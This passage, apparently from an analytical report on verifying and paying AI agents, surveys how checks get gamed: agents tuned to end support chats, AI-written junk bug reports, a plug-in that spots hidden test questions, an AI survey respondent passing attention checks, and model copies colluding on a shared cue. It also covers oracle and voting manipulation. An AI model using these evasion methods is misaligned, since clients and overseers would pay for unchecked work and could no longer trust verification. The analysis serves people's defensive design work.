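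The terms are not evidence that either company's agent has responded to this incentive. One client's comment under Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions* does suggest how misleading it can be to treat a customer's silence as success. In an informal test of about 100 real tickets, the client found that around 30% had not been resolved automatically. In one example, a customer looked at some suggested articles and then waited more than 72 hours, until an employee replied on Monday morning. The software counted the wait as a success. The complaint concerns an older rule, which Zendesk described as 72 hours of inactivity plus an AI check that the reply was relevant. It is evidence of miscounting, but not of an agent putting customers off.

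To detect discouragement, a client could randomly send some customers to an agent tuned on resolutions and others to an untuned one, then count how many in each group telephoned, opened a new ticket or cancelled within a month. If more of the tuned agent's customers went silent but just as many telephoned, the agent would have learned to end conversations rather than solve problems.

### Strong pay on the part that is measured

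The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 why paying more for a measured result can make the work as a whole worse. Most jobs have several parts, and the client can measure only some of them. Pay affects how people divide their effort between the parts as well as how hard they work, so paying more for the measured parts can draw effort away from the others.

Suppose an hour of work is equally demanding whichever part of a job it goes to. An hour on the measured part earns a payment of b, while an hour on the unmeasured part brings only a benefit k, such as pride in the work or the hope of repeat business. As long as b is greater than k, the worker gains by moving another hour to the measured part. A teacher with a large bonus for test scores will drill pupils for the test and spend less time encouraging curiosity, even if the teacher cares about both.

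A support agent's effort is the computing it uses. Suppose its operator can spend one more cent per conversation on either polishing the agent's closing message or looking up the customer's account. Polishing raises the chance of being paid by two percentage points. The lookup raises the chance of solving the problem by four points but the chance of payment by only half a point, because most customers stop replying either way. At $0.99 per resolution, polishing brings in about two cents and the lookup about half a cent. Tripling the price makes both more profitable, but polishing still brings in four times as much, so the operator would still choose it first. A higher price favoured honest work in the bug-fix example only because good fixes passed the tests more often than shortcuts did.

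Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a flat wage can be the best contract when an important part of the job is hard to measure. They also suggested giving the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to someone else. A business could pay per resolution for password resets, where a successful login confirms the result, and a monthly fee for handling complaints.

The argument does not apply perfectly to AI, because a person has limited hours, while an operator can buy more computing and do both the measured and unmeasured parts of a task well. But someone has to want to pay for the unmeasured part. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, training on rubrics had a similar effect without any money involved, improving completeness while reducing accuracy.

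### False reports and the cost of reading them

A software bug bounty pays people who find security flaws and report them privately. The verifiers are usually engineers who know the code, and they are hard to fool. A bounty can still fail even if it never pays for a false claim, because someone has to read all the false claims.

Suppose a bug bounty program pays $500 for a real flaw, and an AI agent can write a plausible report for ten cents. Sending the report is worthwhile if it has more than a one in 5,000 chance of being right. An engineer needs an hour to check it, which costs the program $100. If 15% of reports describe real flaws, the program spends about $667 on checking for each flaw it finds. If the share falls to 5%, it spends $2,000. Lowering the reward to $50 would hardly deter the sender, because any report with more than a one in 500 chance of being right would still be worth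 sending.

The best-known case is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on phones, cars and televisions. Junk reports written with AI intensified during 2025, according to *High-Quality Chaos* by curl's lead developer (Stenberg, 2026), and the project closed its bug bounty on 1 February 2026. Many of the reports took significant time and effort to disprove, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

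The junk reports then largely stopped. From March, about 15% to 16% of reports described confirmed vulnerabilities, the same share as before AI or slightly more, and a larger share of the others identified ordinary bugs. Stenberg attributes the improvement to changes in tooling rather than to the end of the bounty. When asked on a social network what the project had changed, he replied, under the username bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Developers of many other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they had seen the same improvement.

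Better tools cannot be the whole explanation, though, because some paid programs were still receiving many worthless reports. Computing reports that submissions to Bugcrowd, a large bounty platform, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and that most were false or of low quality. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April for the same reason. On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). The company blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". These cases fit the idea that money attracts careless reports while unpaid reporters choose more carefully what to submit, but the projects differ in too many other ways for the comparison to settle the question.

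Better reports did not reduce the work at curl either. By May, the project was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) describes spending almost all his days on them, since he has to verify each claim and judge its importance, and each real flaw needs a patch and a public notice. Still, only 15% of the reports are confirmed as vulnerabilities. The maintainers eventually refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) calls this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. There was no emergency, though he could not yet know whether attackers had found anything in the meantime.

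Rejecting every report in this way, good or bad, means that researchers who do careful work lose income because of those who don't. Submission fees or deposits would shift some of the cost of review to the sender. Marketplaces for AI agents have less room to absorb that cost than Google does because their jobs are so small. At $30 an hour, two minutes spent reading a submission costs a dollar.

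## Known-answer questions and comparison between workers

Crowd-work platforms faced this problem before AI agents did. On a site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, a client can pay thousands of strangers a few cents each to label images or transcribe recordings. The client can't check every answer, because checking a label properly takes about as long as making one. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing*, a survey by Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues (2018), concludes that the platforms were poorly protected against cheating.

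The most common safeguard is to hide *known-answer questions*, also called gold questions, among the real ones, so that a worker who wants to pass has to answer every question carefully.

Some clients use known-answer questions only as an entry quiz, which shows what a worker can do but doesn't ensure that it will work as well afterwards. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) mentions the worry that students who grade each other's homework will try hard on the screening test and coast afterwards. An operator could easily do the same by using an expensive model for the quiz and a cheap one for the job.

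Other clients keep testing throughout the job. *Swift Linked Data Miner* (2017) describes a project that put one known-answer question in every set and paid nothing for the set if the worker got that question wrong. Suppose a page of ten yes-or-no questions pays $1 on those terms, and careful work costs three cents a question and is right 95% of the time.

| What the worker does | Chance of payment | Cost | Average profit |
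|---|---|---|---|
| Answers all ten carefully | 95% | $0.30 | $0.65 |
| Guesses all ten | 50% | $0.00 | $0.50 |
| Spots the known-answer question and guesses the rest | 95% | $0.03 | $0.92 |

The check makes honesty the better choice only as long as the worker can't tell which question is the test.

The mix of answers matters too. If 90% of the images in a job are fine and the known-answer questions have the same mix, a worker who always answers "fine" will score 90%, higher than an honest worker who is right 80% of the time. Clients therefore include many known-answer questions where the most common answer is wrong.

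### How many questions it takes

A few known-answer questions are weak evidence about a worker. *Benchmarking Soundtrack Recommendation Systems with SRBench* (2013) describes a job that paid two cents per yes-or-no question and included one known-answer question, or trap, for every five regular questions. The researchers rejected anyone who had answered at least 100 questions and got less than 65% of the traps right. With 20 traps, a worker who guesses will reach 65% about 13% of the time, and an honest worker with 80% accuracy will fall short about 3% of the time. With 100 traps, each error happens at most 0.2% of the time.

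But the client pays to establish the answer to each known-answer question, and pays again each time a worker answers it. *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, by Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, studies this trade-off for jobs such as estimating prices. According to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021), their rule of thumb is to set the number of known-answer questions at about the square root of the number of answers a worker gives. A worker who labels 10,000 images would get about 100. *Swift Linked Data Miner* cites a good practice of using known-answer questions for 10% to 20% of all questions, which would give the same worker at least 1,000.

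The square-root rule is meant for measuring how good workers are. Deterring workers who adjust their effort to the test is harder. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) analyse a company that pays people to label training data for language models and gives a bonus to those who pass a test on *n* known-answer questions. In ordinary statistics, such a test improves exponentially as *n* grows, but when workers choose their effort with the test in mind, it improves only in proportion to √(n log n). The company therefore needs roughly four times as many questions to halve its losses. They also recommend questions whose answers are nearly certain and that look like all the others. In an experiment on the survey platform Prolific, such questions revealed more about how people were working than the usual attention checks did.

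### How workers can recognise the questions

Good known-answer questions are expensive to write, so clients write only a few and reuse them. If a client wants three opinions on every image, each ordinary question appears three times in the whole job, but a known-answer question may appear dozens of times. Workers who compare notes can therefore identify the known-answer questions by counting how often each question appears, even if they don't know any of the answers.

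Checco, Bates and Demartini turned this into a practical attack in *All That Glitters Is Gold* (2018) and tested it more thoroughly in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (2020). Each colluding worker installs a browser plug-in.

1. It strips out anything that identifies the worker and computes a short fingerprint of each question on the page.
2. It sends the fingerprints to a shared server. Similar questions have similar fingerprints, so the server can group questions that a program has generated by changing a few numbers.
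3. The server counts how often each question has appeared and looks for two clusters, a large one of rare questions and a small one of frequent ones.
4. Once the two clusters are clear enough, the plug-in marks the questions on the worker's screen that are probably tests.

The researchers first calculated how fast this would work on a job with 2,000 ordinary questions and 100 known-answer ones, using the default settings of the platform Figure Eight. Each new worker took a quiz of ten known-answer questions and then saw one more on every page of ten questions. After 50 workers had done one page each, a known-answer question would have appeared 5.5 times on average and an ordinary one about 0.2 times. Checco and colleagues put the chance of recognising a known-answer question by then at over 99.9%. That looks high for the rule they describe, which identifies a question as known-answer only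 after it has appeared more than three times. Simple arithmetic gives about 81% after 50 workers and 99.7% after 100, which is still early in the job.

Checco and colleagues then replayed the records of two real jobs in which workers had classified sentences from political texts. The first had 29,594 answers from 336 workers, and an unusually high 12.4% of its questions had known answers. They also removed some of these questions to test a more typical share. They assumed that everyone used the plug-in, and that workers answered marked questions as they had in reality and guessed on the rest.

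Average accuracy on the known-answer questions never fell below 70%, the platform's threshold for rejecting a worker. When known-answer questions were scarce, or each ordinary question went to only a few workers, people eventually read only two questions in ten and needed a fifth of their original time. The client would have seen acceptable scores but received guesses for the other eight. In the second job, with 76,183 answers from 230 workers, accuracy fell by about 4% and workers saved half their time.

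The attack is much weaker if few workers join in. If only 10% colluded, the plug-in would never have more information than it had a tenth of the way through the original job, and would save almost no time. Recruiting enough people may be the hardest part of the attack for a human crowd. An operator that runs most of the agents on a job doesn't have to recruit anyone, and needs only a shared file where its agents record the questions they have seen.

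### What people did with the answers marked

Checco and colleagues also tested a version of the plug-in with 244 real workers from 46 countries. The workers read customer reviews of clothes and shoes and decided whether each mentioned a problem with size or fit. Some saw every known-answer question marked, some saw unreliable marks, and some saw no marks.

With reliable marks, people spent more time on the marked questions, as expected, but they did not neglect the others. After the first three pages, their accuracy on the unmarked questions was 92%, compared with 64% in the group without the plug-in. Average accuracy per page rose from 79.4% to 87.3%, with no significant change in time per page. Unreliable marks made no detectable difference. The researchers suggest that people may work better when they are less worried about a hidden test.

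This is encouraging about people, though the participants knew that the plug-in came from the client, and the job had only 100 questions. It is weak evidence about AI agents, because an agent doesn't get nervous and an operator that compares profits would notice the difference between 65 and 92 cents a page.

The result does fit another use of known-answer questions, which is to mark them openly and tell workers how they did. Hettiachchi and colleagues tried this with people drawing boxes around faces in photographs. Of the five common methods they compared, including bonuses and higher pay for crowded pictures, only open feedback improved the work. Their best version raised accuracy by about 7%. Such feedback helps workers who want to do well, but catching workers who don't is a separate problem.

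### Defences against recognition

The obvious defence is a larger stock of known-answer questions. Checco and colleagues estimate that raising their share from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of the job, because experts have to write the answers. In their simulations, showing the least-used known-answer questions first made no significant difference. Collecting more opinions on each ordinary question, so that ordinary questions also appear often, helped little and cost more.

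Clients could look for workers who rush through the ordinary questions, but this would also flag honest people who work quickly, and an agent could avoid detection by waiting. Clients could also look for workers who agree with others on the known-answer questions and disagree on everything else, but colluders can get around this check by always choosing the first option. Turning the text into images would stop a plug-in that reads the page's code, but probably not an agent that can read images.

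Keeping the same workers for longer is more promising. Every newcomer takes a quiz that exposes ten more known-answer questions, so a job done by a few long-serving workers exposes fewer of them. In the researchers' model, if workers averaged 30 questions each and more than 16% of questions had known answers, the chance of recognising one was still below 20% a quarter of the way through the job. With AI agents, though, a few busy accounts might share one memory.

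It would be best for a program to generate new test questions every time, provided that they differ enough to have unrelated fingerprints. This is feasible for arithmetic but hard for political texts. Alternatively, an expert can answer a random sample of the items that the worker has already labelled. The worker then cannot recognise the test questions in advance, but each expert answer can be used only once.

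### Passing as a person

Surveys use attention checks, which are a simpler version of known-answer questions. Respondents might have to choose "strongly disagree" or answer a question about a paragraph they have just read. Any attentive person can pass, so the check is meant to remove careless people and simple bots.

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI survey respondent that passed almost all the attention checks it was given. The program gave OpenAI's o4-mini model a general instruction of about 500 words and an invented person to play, with an age, education, income and home state. It also recorded earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. Westwood ran 20 attention checks from the research literature 300 times each, with a new invented person every time. The model made ten mistakes in 6,000 trials,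 a pass rate of 99.8%.

Some researchers have tried the opposite approach, asking for things that a language model can do and most people can't, such as writing a program in the old language Fortran or reciting the US Constitution. One model declined 97.7% of these requests, usually with some version of "I don't know". When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, the model typed 17 every time, as did seven of nine other models.

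Westwood's program can also imitate reading times, mouse movements and typing errors, but most of the experiments ran without this to save time. The 99.8% therefore measures only the answers, and a survey company might still catch such a program by its behaviour. The model also correctly named 75% of US state capitals, more than a typical respondent would, which was a slight sign that it wasn't human.

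An attention check that AI agents pass more often than people do increases the agents' share of the remaining respondents. Suppose 100 of 1,000 respondents are agents and 90% of the people pass. The check removes 90 people and almost no agents, so the agents' share rises from 10% to 11%. Westwood estimates that completing a survey with an agent costs about five cents and typically pays $1.50, which gives people a clear incentive to use agents.

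How often this happens is much less clear. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) covers a study that answers "not yet". Two of the study's authors work for Prolific, which has an interest in that answer, but Natalia Pinzón, an outside researcher, called the analysis rigorous. Pinzón sees a broader problem in coordinated fraud by people, some of whom use language models. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* comes from researchers who had suspected bots in their own Prolific data because of odd response times. They now accept a critic's demonstration that this evidence was not enough, but they also show that bots made by prompting alone can complete three standard experiments.

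This harms anyone who pays for human judgement, including a client who uses human reviewers or customer ratings to check an agent's work. It doesn't harm a client who openly hires an AI agent to label images, because that client wants correct labels no matter who makes them, and a hidden known-answer question measures accuracy equally well for people and machines.

### Paying for agreement

For many jobs, nobody has questions with known answers to hide among the others. For example, a client may want ten thousand product descriptions labelled "fine" or "faulty" but have no expert to judge even a hundred of them. The client can still give each description to two workers and compare their answers.

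The simplest scheme pays both workers when they agree, but two workers who always say "fine" would then be paid every time. Voting has the same weakness when voters earn more for siding with the majority, as in the token-holder votes that settle some blockchain disputes.

Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a correction in which each worker gets a point for agreeing with a partner on an item they have both judged, and loses a point if its answer on a different item matches the partner's answer on a third. Answers about unrelated items can match only because of the workers' general habits, so the deduction removes the agreement those habits would produce.

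Suppose 90% of the descriptions are fine and two honest workers are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. On a shared item, both are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both are wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they agree with probability 0.68. Each says "fine" on 74% of items, because 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. On different items, their answers match with probability 0.74² + 0.26², or about 0.615. The average score is the difference, 0.68 − 0.615 = 0.065.

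| How both workers answer | Match on the same item | Match on different items | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly, 80% accurate | 0.68 | 0.615 | 0.065 |
| Honestly, always right | 1 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Always "fine" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| At random, "fine" 90% of the time | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |

Lazy workers now earn nothing. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if everyone else works honestly, a worker does best by working honestly too, and that no other stable pattern of behaviour pays the workers more. The client doesn't need to know the right answers or how good the workers are.

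But the reward for honesty is small and noisy. Each item scores 1, 0 or −1, and it would take over 400 items to clearly distinguish an average of 0.065 from zero. The signal is stronger on jobs with more evenly mixed answers.

### A cue that beats honest work

The proof assumes that workers can learn about an item only by doing the work, but every item has features that anyone can see at a glance. A product description, for example, has a length and a first letter.

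Both workers could answer "fine" when the description has an even number of words and "faulty" when it has an odd number. If this splits the items evenly, their answers always agree on a shared item and match on different items half the time, so they score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. This is nearly eight times the honest workers' score and well above the 0.18 for workers who never make a mistake. If judging a description properly costs five cents, the client has to pay about 77 cents a point to cover it. At that rate, workers who only count words earn 39 cents an item without judging any descriptions.

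In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove that no payment rule can fix this if it sets pay only by comparing workers' reports and works without advance knowledge of how answers are distributed. For each such rule, there is some situation in which all the workers would be better off reporting an easily observed cue, such as word count, than doing the work. Word counts match perfectly, and the rule can measure only how closely the reports match, not which feature of the items they describe.

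Coordination is a practical obstacle for human workers, because they have to switch together and choose the same cue. A worker who switches to counting words while everyone else is honest will score zero, because word counts have nothing to do with the honest answers. Gao and colleagues cite several experiments in which people reported truthfully and one in which they settled on uninformative answers.

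### Copies of one model

That obstacle may not exist when the two workers are copies of one AI model. Copies with the same instructions tend to respond to the same surface features in the same way, so they can base their answers on the same cue without exchanging a message or intending to cheat. If the model is biased toward accepting long descriptions, every copy will answer "fine" for the long ones.

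This rule can reward errors even when the workers are honest. If two copies of a model are each 80% accurate and make exactly the same mistakes, they always agree on a shared item. They therefore score 1 − 0.615 = 0.385, six times as much as two independent workers of the same accuracy. If the developer then corrected all the model's mistakes, the score would fall to 0.18, because the shared errors had made the answers more varied and the rule rewards answers that vary together.

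Training or selecting agents on such a score would push them in the same direction. A person who answers from a cue that no other worker is using loses money, but a change to a model's weights or standard instructions alters every copy at once, so the copies would still match each other. An operator that kept whichever instructions earned the most could therefore end up with agents that answer from a meaningless cue, even if it never looked for one.

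None of these studies tested copies of a model under this kind of payment, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown. Indirect evidence suggests that the problem is real. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* found that text from language models is more alike than text from people. When Kohli tested voting by AI judges, even models from different families made many of the same mistakes. Pairing agents that run on different models should help, but it will not make their errors independent, and the client often has to trust the operator about which model an agent uses.

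### A few trusted checks

Occasionally comparing workers' answers with a trusted rater's means that workers can't rely on agreeing with each other to get paid. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if each item has even a small chance of going to a trusted rater, honest effort becomes essentially the only stable outcome. But this proof also assumes that the workers share no low-effort cue on which to base their answers.

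Gao and colleagues concluded that a client with access to trusted checks should stop comparing workers with each other. They recommend that the client instead check a random share of items, pay for those according to how well the worker's answers agree with the trusted ones, and pay a flat amount for the rest.

The product-description example shows why. Suppose an expert checks a share *p* of the items, and each check is scored by the same formula, with the expert as the partner. An honest worker who is 80% accurate matches a perfect expert on 0.80 of shared items and 0.692 of pairs of different items, for a score of 0.108. Counting words or always saying "fine" scores zero. At $5 a point, the honest worker earns 54 cents more per check. Honest work costs five cents an item, so it is worth doing when 0.54 × *p* is more than 0.05, which requires checking more than about 9% of items.

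If the client replaces the flat pay with payment for agreement between workers, also at $5 a point, workers who all count words earn $2.50 on every unchecked item. The expert then has to check about 82% of the items before they would all do better by being honest. The comparison was meant to reduce checking, but it rewards workers for all counting words, and the checks must first outweigh that reward. Gao and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, adding such a comparison never reduces the amount of checking needed, and that these conditions hold for all the rules of this type they knew of.

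Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as very wasteful at the scale required. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because the comparison rule needs no checks if workers have no cue to share. Gao and colleagues' assumption that workers may have such a cue looks much safer for AI agents that may be copies of one another. Their approach also has some practical support, since two of them had helped run a system of this kind for students grading each other's work in a large class and reported that it worked well over three years.

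Raising the stakes to $10 a point would let the client check only about 4.6% of items. But the worker could then lose $10 on an unlucky check, and somebody has to hold that money in advance. Gao and colleagues leave this out because they assume that rewards cost the client nothing, as with grades. The trusted rater also has to be independent of the workers. If the "expert" is another copy of the workers' model, it can rely on the same cue they do.

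The number of direct checks needed also grows in line with the number of workers. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2017) avoids this by arranging the workers in a tree. The supervisor checks only the workers in the top layer. Each of them shares one item with every worker directly below, and their answer to the shared item is trusted as the correct one. Each lower layer checks the next in the same way. If each worker checks ten others, four layers hold 11,110 workers while the supervisor checks ten.

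De Alfaro and colleagues prove that the incentive to be accurate does not weaken in lower layers, even if the supervisor sometimes makes mistakes. Workers near the top have to be careful because the supervisor may catch them, so workers in the next layer have to be accurate to agree with them. The scheme needs no stock of known-answer questions, and all the checking is also useful work. But it assumes that workers act independently, each for its own pay. An operator with accounts in several layers would have its own agents checking one another, and could accept a few penalties at the top in exchange for easy approvals below.

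## Oracles, votes and disputes: when the verifier can be bought or captured

An operator that controls its own checkers doesn't need to fool them. The tests, AI judges and customers described so far made mistakes, but the people who run a verifier also have their own interests. They may take a bribe, have a bet on the outcome, or skip the checking if nobody would notice.

Blockchain markets offer some of the clearest cases of verifiers being bought or captured, because their programs pay out large sums on a verdict and can rarely recover the money.

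### From an outside fact to a payment

A program on a blockchain can read only what is recorded there, so it can't look up a football score or check whether a bug is fixed. An *oracle* is a system that reports such facts to the program, which then moves money according to the report. In ERC-8183, the evaluator acts as the oracle.

Some oracles automatically copy a number from a market or a website, while others rely on people. The betting site Polymarket uses an oracle called UMA, and ChainSecurity's *Polymarket UMASportsOracle Audit* describes how it settles a bet.

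1. The site sends UMA a question, such as who won a game.
2. Anyone can propose an answer by putting up a deposit.
3. If nobody objects within a set time, the answer stands. The proposer gets the deposit back with a reward, and the site can pay the winners.
4. If somebody objects and puts up a deposit too, the holders of UMA's token vote on the answer.

The voters can also answer that it is too early to tell.

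An attacker can profit from an oracle either by changing the fact itself, which the oracle then reports correctly, or by taking control of the people who report the fact.

### Mango Markets

Mango Markets was a platform where users borrowed cryptocurrency from one another. Borrowers had to put up collateral, which the software valued at the current market price. In October 2022, the trader Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to drive up the price of the platform's own token, MNGO. He then borrowed about $110 million against contracts tied to that price, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*.

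An example with invented numbers shows why this pays. An attacker has 100 million tokens worth 4 cents each, or $4 million, and the platform lends up to half the value of the collateral. Few people trade the token, so buying $3 million worth raises the price to 40 cents. The collateral now counts as $40 million, and the attacker borrows $20 million and never repays it. Once the price falls back, the platform has $4 million in tokens to cover a $20 million loan. The attacker has given up at most $7 million to get $20 million.

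The oracle in this example never reports a wrong price, so adding more honest reporters would not help. Using an average price over several days would help, as would lending no more than the collateral would fetch in a real sale. In general, a payment that depends on a fact is safe only while changing the fact costs more than the payment is worth.

A jury convicted Eisenberg in 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian vacated the first two convictions and acquitted him of wire fraud, ruling that the evidence did not support the jury's finding that he had made false statements to the platform (Bloomberg Law, *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case*, 2025). Mango Markets had no terms of service, and the judge saw no evidence that pressing a button marked "borrow" created a duty to repay. The judge also accepted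 that the platform had measured the actual value of the collateral, so Eisenberg had not misrepresented it.

Prosecutors appealed the acquittal and filed their brief in December 2025. They argue that the word "borrow" implies repayment and that the platform's user guide set out borrowers' obligations. They also see no real difference between this software and the programs banks use to approve loans. The appeal still appears to be pending.

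The ruling does not make manipulation legal, since prosecutors could still retry the two vacated charges. But it should worry a client who promises to pay an agent $500 when a website's visitor counter reaches 10,000 and sets no other terms. If the agent's operator sends 10,000 bots, the counter is correct and the operator may never have made a false statement. If the terms required human visitors, the client could at least claim that the operator broke them.

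Someone can sometimes change an oracle's answer just by changing the source it reads. Polymarket took bets on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian city of Myrnohrad by mid-November 2025. According to 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*, just as the bet was being settled, someone edited the map that the site relied on so that it showed a Russian advance that had not happened. The checks in Stone's proposal that look for text on a web page have the same weakness, because anyone who can edit the page can trigger the payment.

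### The Ukraine minerals bet

On Polymarket, people buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. In March 2025, people had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with US President Donald Trump before April. The bet was settled as "yes" although the two countries had not reached an agreement, according to CoinDesk's *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (2025). The market's odds of a deal jumped from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, so a share bought for about 9 cents soon paid a dollar.

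At the time, anyone could propose an answer with a $750 deposit. After somebody challenged the "yes" answer, the question went to a vote, and a large holder of UMA tokens cast a substantial number of votes for "yes", according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. CoinDesk identified a wallet, BornTooLate.eth, whose holdings of about 1.3 million tokens made it one of the five largest voters. Polymarket admitted that the bet had been settled too soon and against its users' expectations, but it defended the voting process and refused refunds because it did not consider this a "market failure".

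Many users suspected that the large holder had manipulated the result. They may be right, but the public evidence doesn't prove it, and the holder may have misread the news. Large holders also have a reason not to manipulate votes, because a scandal could wipe out much of the value of their tokens. At 50 cents each, for example, 1.3 million tokens would be worth $650,000.

UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, makes much the same argument. He told DL News that holders hope their tokens will rise in price, and that the tokens would lose all their value if the voting were faulty or rigged. He was responding to a different disputed bet, in June 2025, and said he had seen no evidence of collusion in it.

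The argument holds as long as the tokens are worth more than the bets they decide. Suppose the tokens used in a vote are worth $40 million. Buying a majority costs a little over $20 million, so an attacker who could win $30 million from a false result would profit even if the tokens then became worthless. Polymarket's bets can be large. In January 2025, some users protested the outcome of a $120 million bet on whether the US would ban TikTok.

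UMA later changed its rules for proposals but not for voting. In *UMIP-189*, Poettcker (2025) proposed a contract that lets Polymarket manage its own requests. UMA's token holders approved it on 6 August 2025, according to The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*. Where Polymarket uses a whitelist, only addresses on it can now propose answers. According to UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist*, an address qualifies for the default list if it has made at least five proposals in the past six months with an accuracy above 95%.

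UMA argued in *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) that the list would reduce poor and premature proposals while keeping disputes open to everyone. In the first month, incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68%, according to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025). These are UMA's own figures for a single month, but drops this large are probably real. The list might well have prevented the premature "yes" in March, but it would not have changed the result once the question went to a vote, because the same token holders still decide disputes.

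### A bribe that may cost nothing

A vote needs some way to reward careful voters when nobody knows the right answer for certain. The common solution is to pay those who side with the majority. Voters then have the best chance of being paid if they vote the way they expect the others to, whether they expect the truth or the same lie from everyone.

In 2015, Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, described a cheap way to move voters from the first situation to the second. Suppose 101 people vote on whether an agent has finished a job, and everyone in the majority gets $1. The agent has not finished. A briber publicly promises to pay $1.10 to each person who votes "finished", but only if "finished" loses. Each voter then faces these payments.

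| | Most others vote "not finished" | Most others vote "finished" |
|---|---|---|
| Vote "not finished" | $1.00 | $0 |
| Vote "finished", no bribe on offer | $0 | $1.00 |
| Vote "finished", bribe on offer | $1.10 | $1.00 |

With the bribe on offer, voting "finished" pays better whichever way the majority of the others vote. (If the others split evenly, both votes pay $1.) So everyone who cares only about money votes "finished", "finished" wins, the voting system pays them for the false verdict, and the briber owes nothing. Buterin called this the P + epsilon attack, where P is the normal reward ($1 here) and epsilon is the small extra amount (ten cents here).

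Voters have to believe the promise. At worst, the briber would owe $55, if 50 people took the bribe and "finished" still lost. A blockchain program can hold that $55 and pay it out automatically, so nobody has to trust the briber. If the false verdict releases $200 from escrow, locking up $55 for a day is well worth it.

If voters in the minority lose a $10 deposit, the briber has to promise $11.10 per vote and lock up $555. This keeps out bribers who can't raise the money, but a successful attack still costs the briber nothing.

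The attack is weak because it relies on what voters believe about each other. If only ten people take the offer, the briber pays $11 and loses the vote. The voters could also agree to exploit the briber, with 51 voting truthfully and 50 taking the bribe. Together they would collect $106 instead of the usual $101, though everyone would prefer to be one of the 50. Someone could also offer a matching reward for voting truthfully. And many people would refuse to lie for ten cents, or would never hear of the offer.

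Some of these obstacles might disappear if the voters are AI agents. An operator can program an agent to look for such offers and take any that pay, and if most of the voters are copies of one model with similar instructions, the briber can first test the offer on another copy. This has not been tested in the research described here, so it is only a guess that the attack would work better on AI voters than on people.

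### When checking does not pay

A verifier can also fail without being dishonest. In *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer* (2015), Loi Luu and colleagues described a "verifier's dilemma" in Ethereum as it then worked. Computers called miners competed to add the next batch of transactions and earn a reward. They were also supposed to rerun the programs in batches that others had added, but they earned nothing for this. A miner that spent a long time rerunning a program fell behind in the competition, while one that skipped it risked building on an invalid batch. Luu and colleagues suggested keeping the computations so small that miners would gain little by skipping them.

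A reward for catching cheats does not remove the dilemma. Suppose that checking a bug fix costs $1 and that a checker who finds a fake one earns $20. If 10% of fixes are fake, the average check earns $2, for a profit of $1. If only 2% are fake, the average check earns 40 cents, for a loss of 60 cents. Checkers then stop checking, cheating becomes safe, and more agents cheat until checking pays again. In this simple model, the share of fakes settles at around 5%, where checkers break even.

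Heavier penalties don't reduce the share of fixes that are fake. Suppose a fake fix always gets paid unless someone checks it, and faking saves the agent $7.50. If a caught agent loses its $20 fee, cheating stops paying once 37.5% of jobs get checked. Adding a $30 fine lowers that threshold to 15%. But checkers still need 5% of fixes to be fake before they earn anything, so the fine reduces checking rather than cheating. To reduce cheating, a marketplace has to make checks cheaper, pay more for each catch, or pay for checks that find nothing.

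An evaluator paid a flat fee can cheat even more easily by approving everything unread. If it gets $1 per verdict and reading the work costs 50 cents, skipping the reading doubles its profit. If 95% of the work is good, its verdicts will be right 95% of the time, which may be better than a careful AI judge would do.

### Evaluators who are on somebody's side

In April 2026, the survey *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* listed four attacks on the evaluators in systems like ERC-8183.

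- The provider secretly pays the evaluator to approve bad work.
- An attacker registers many evaluators under different names, so that the system is more likely to choose one of them.
- The same party controls the provider and the evaluator.
- An attacker sees that the system is about to assign an evaluator and gets its own transaction in first, so that its own evaluator gets the job.

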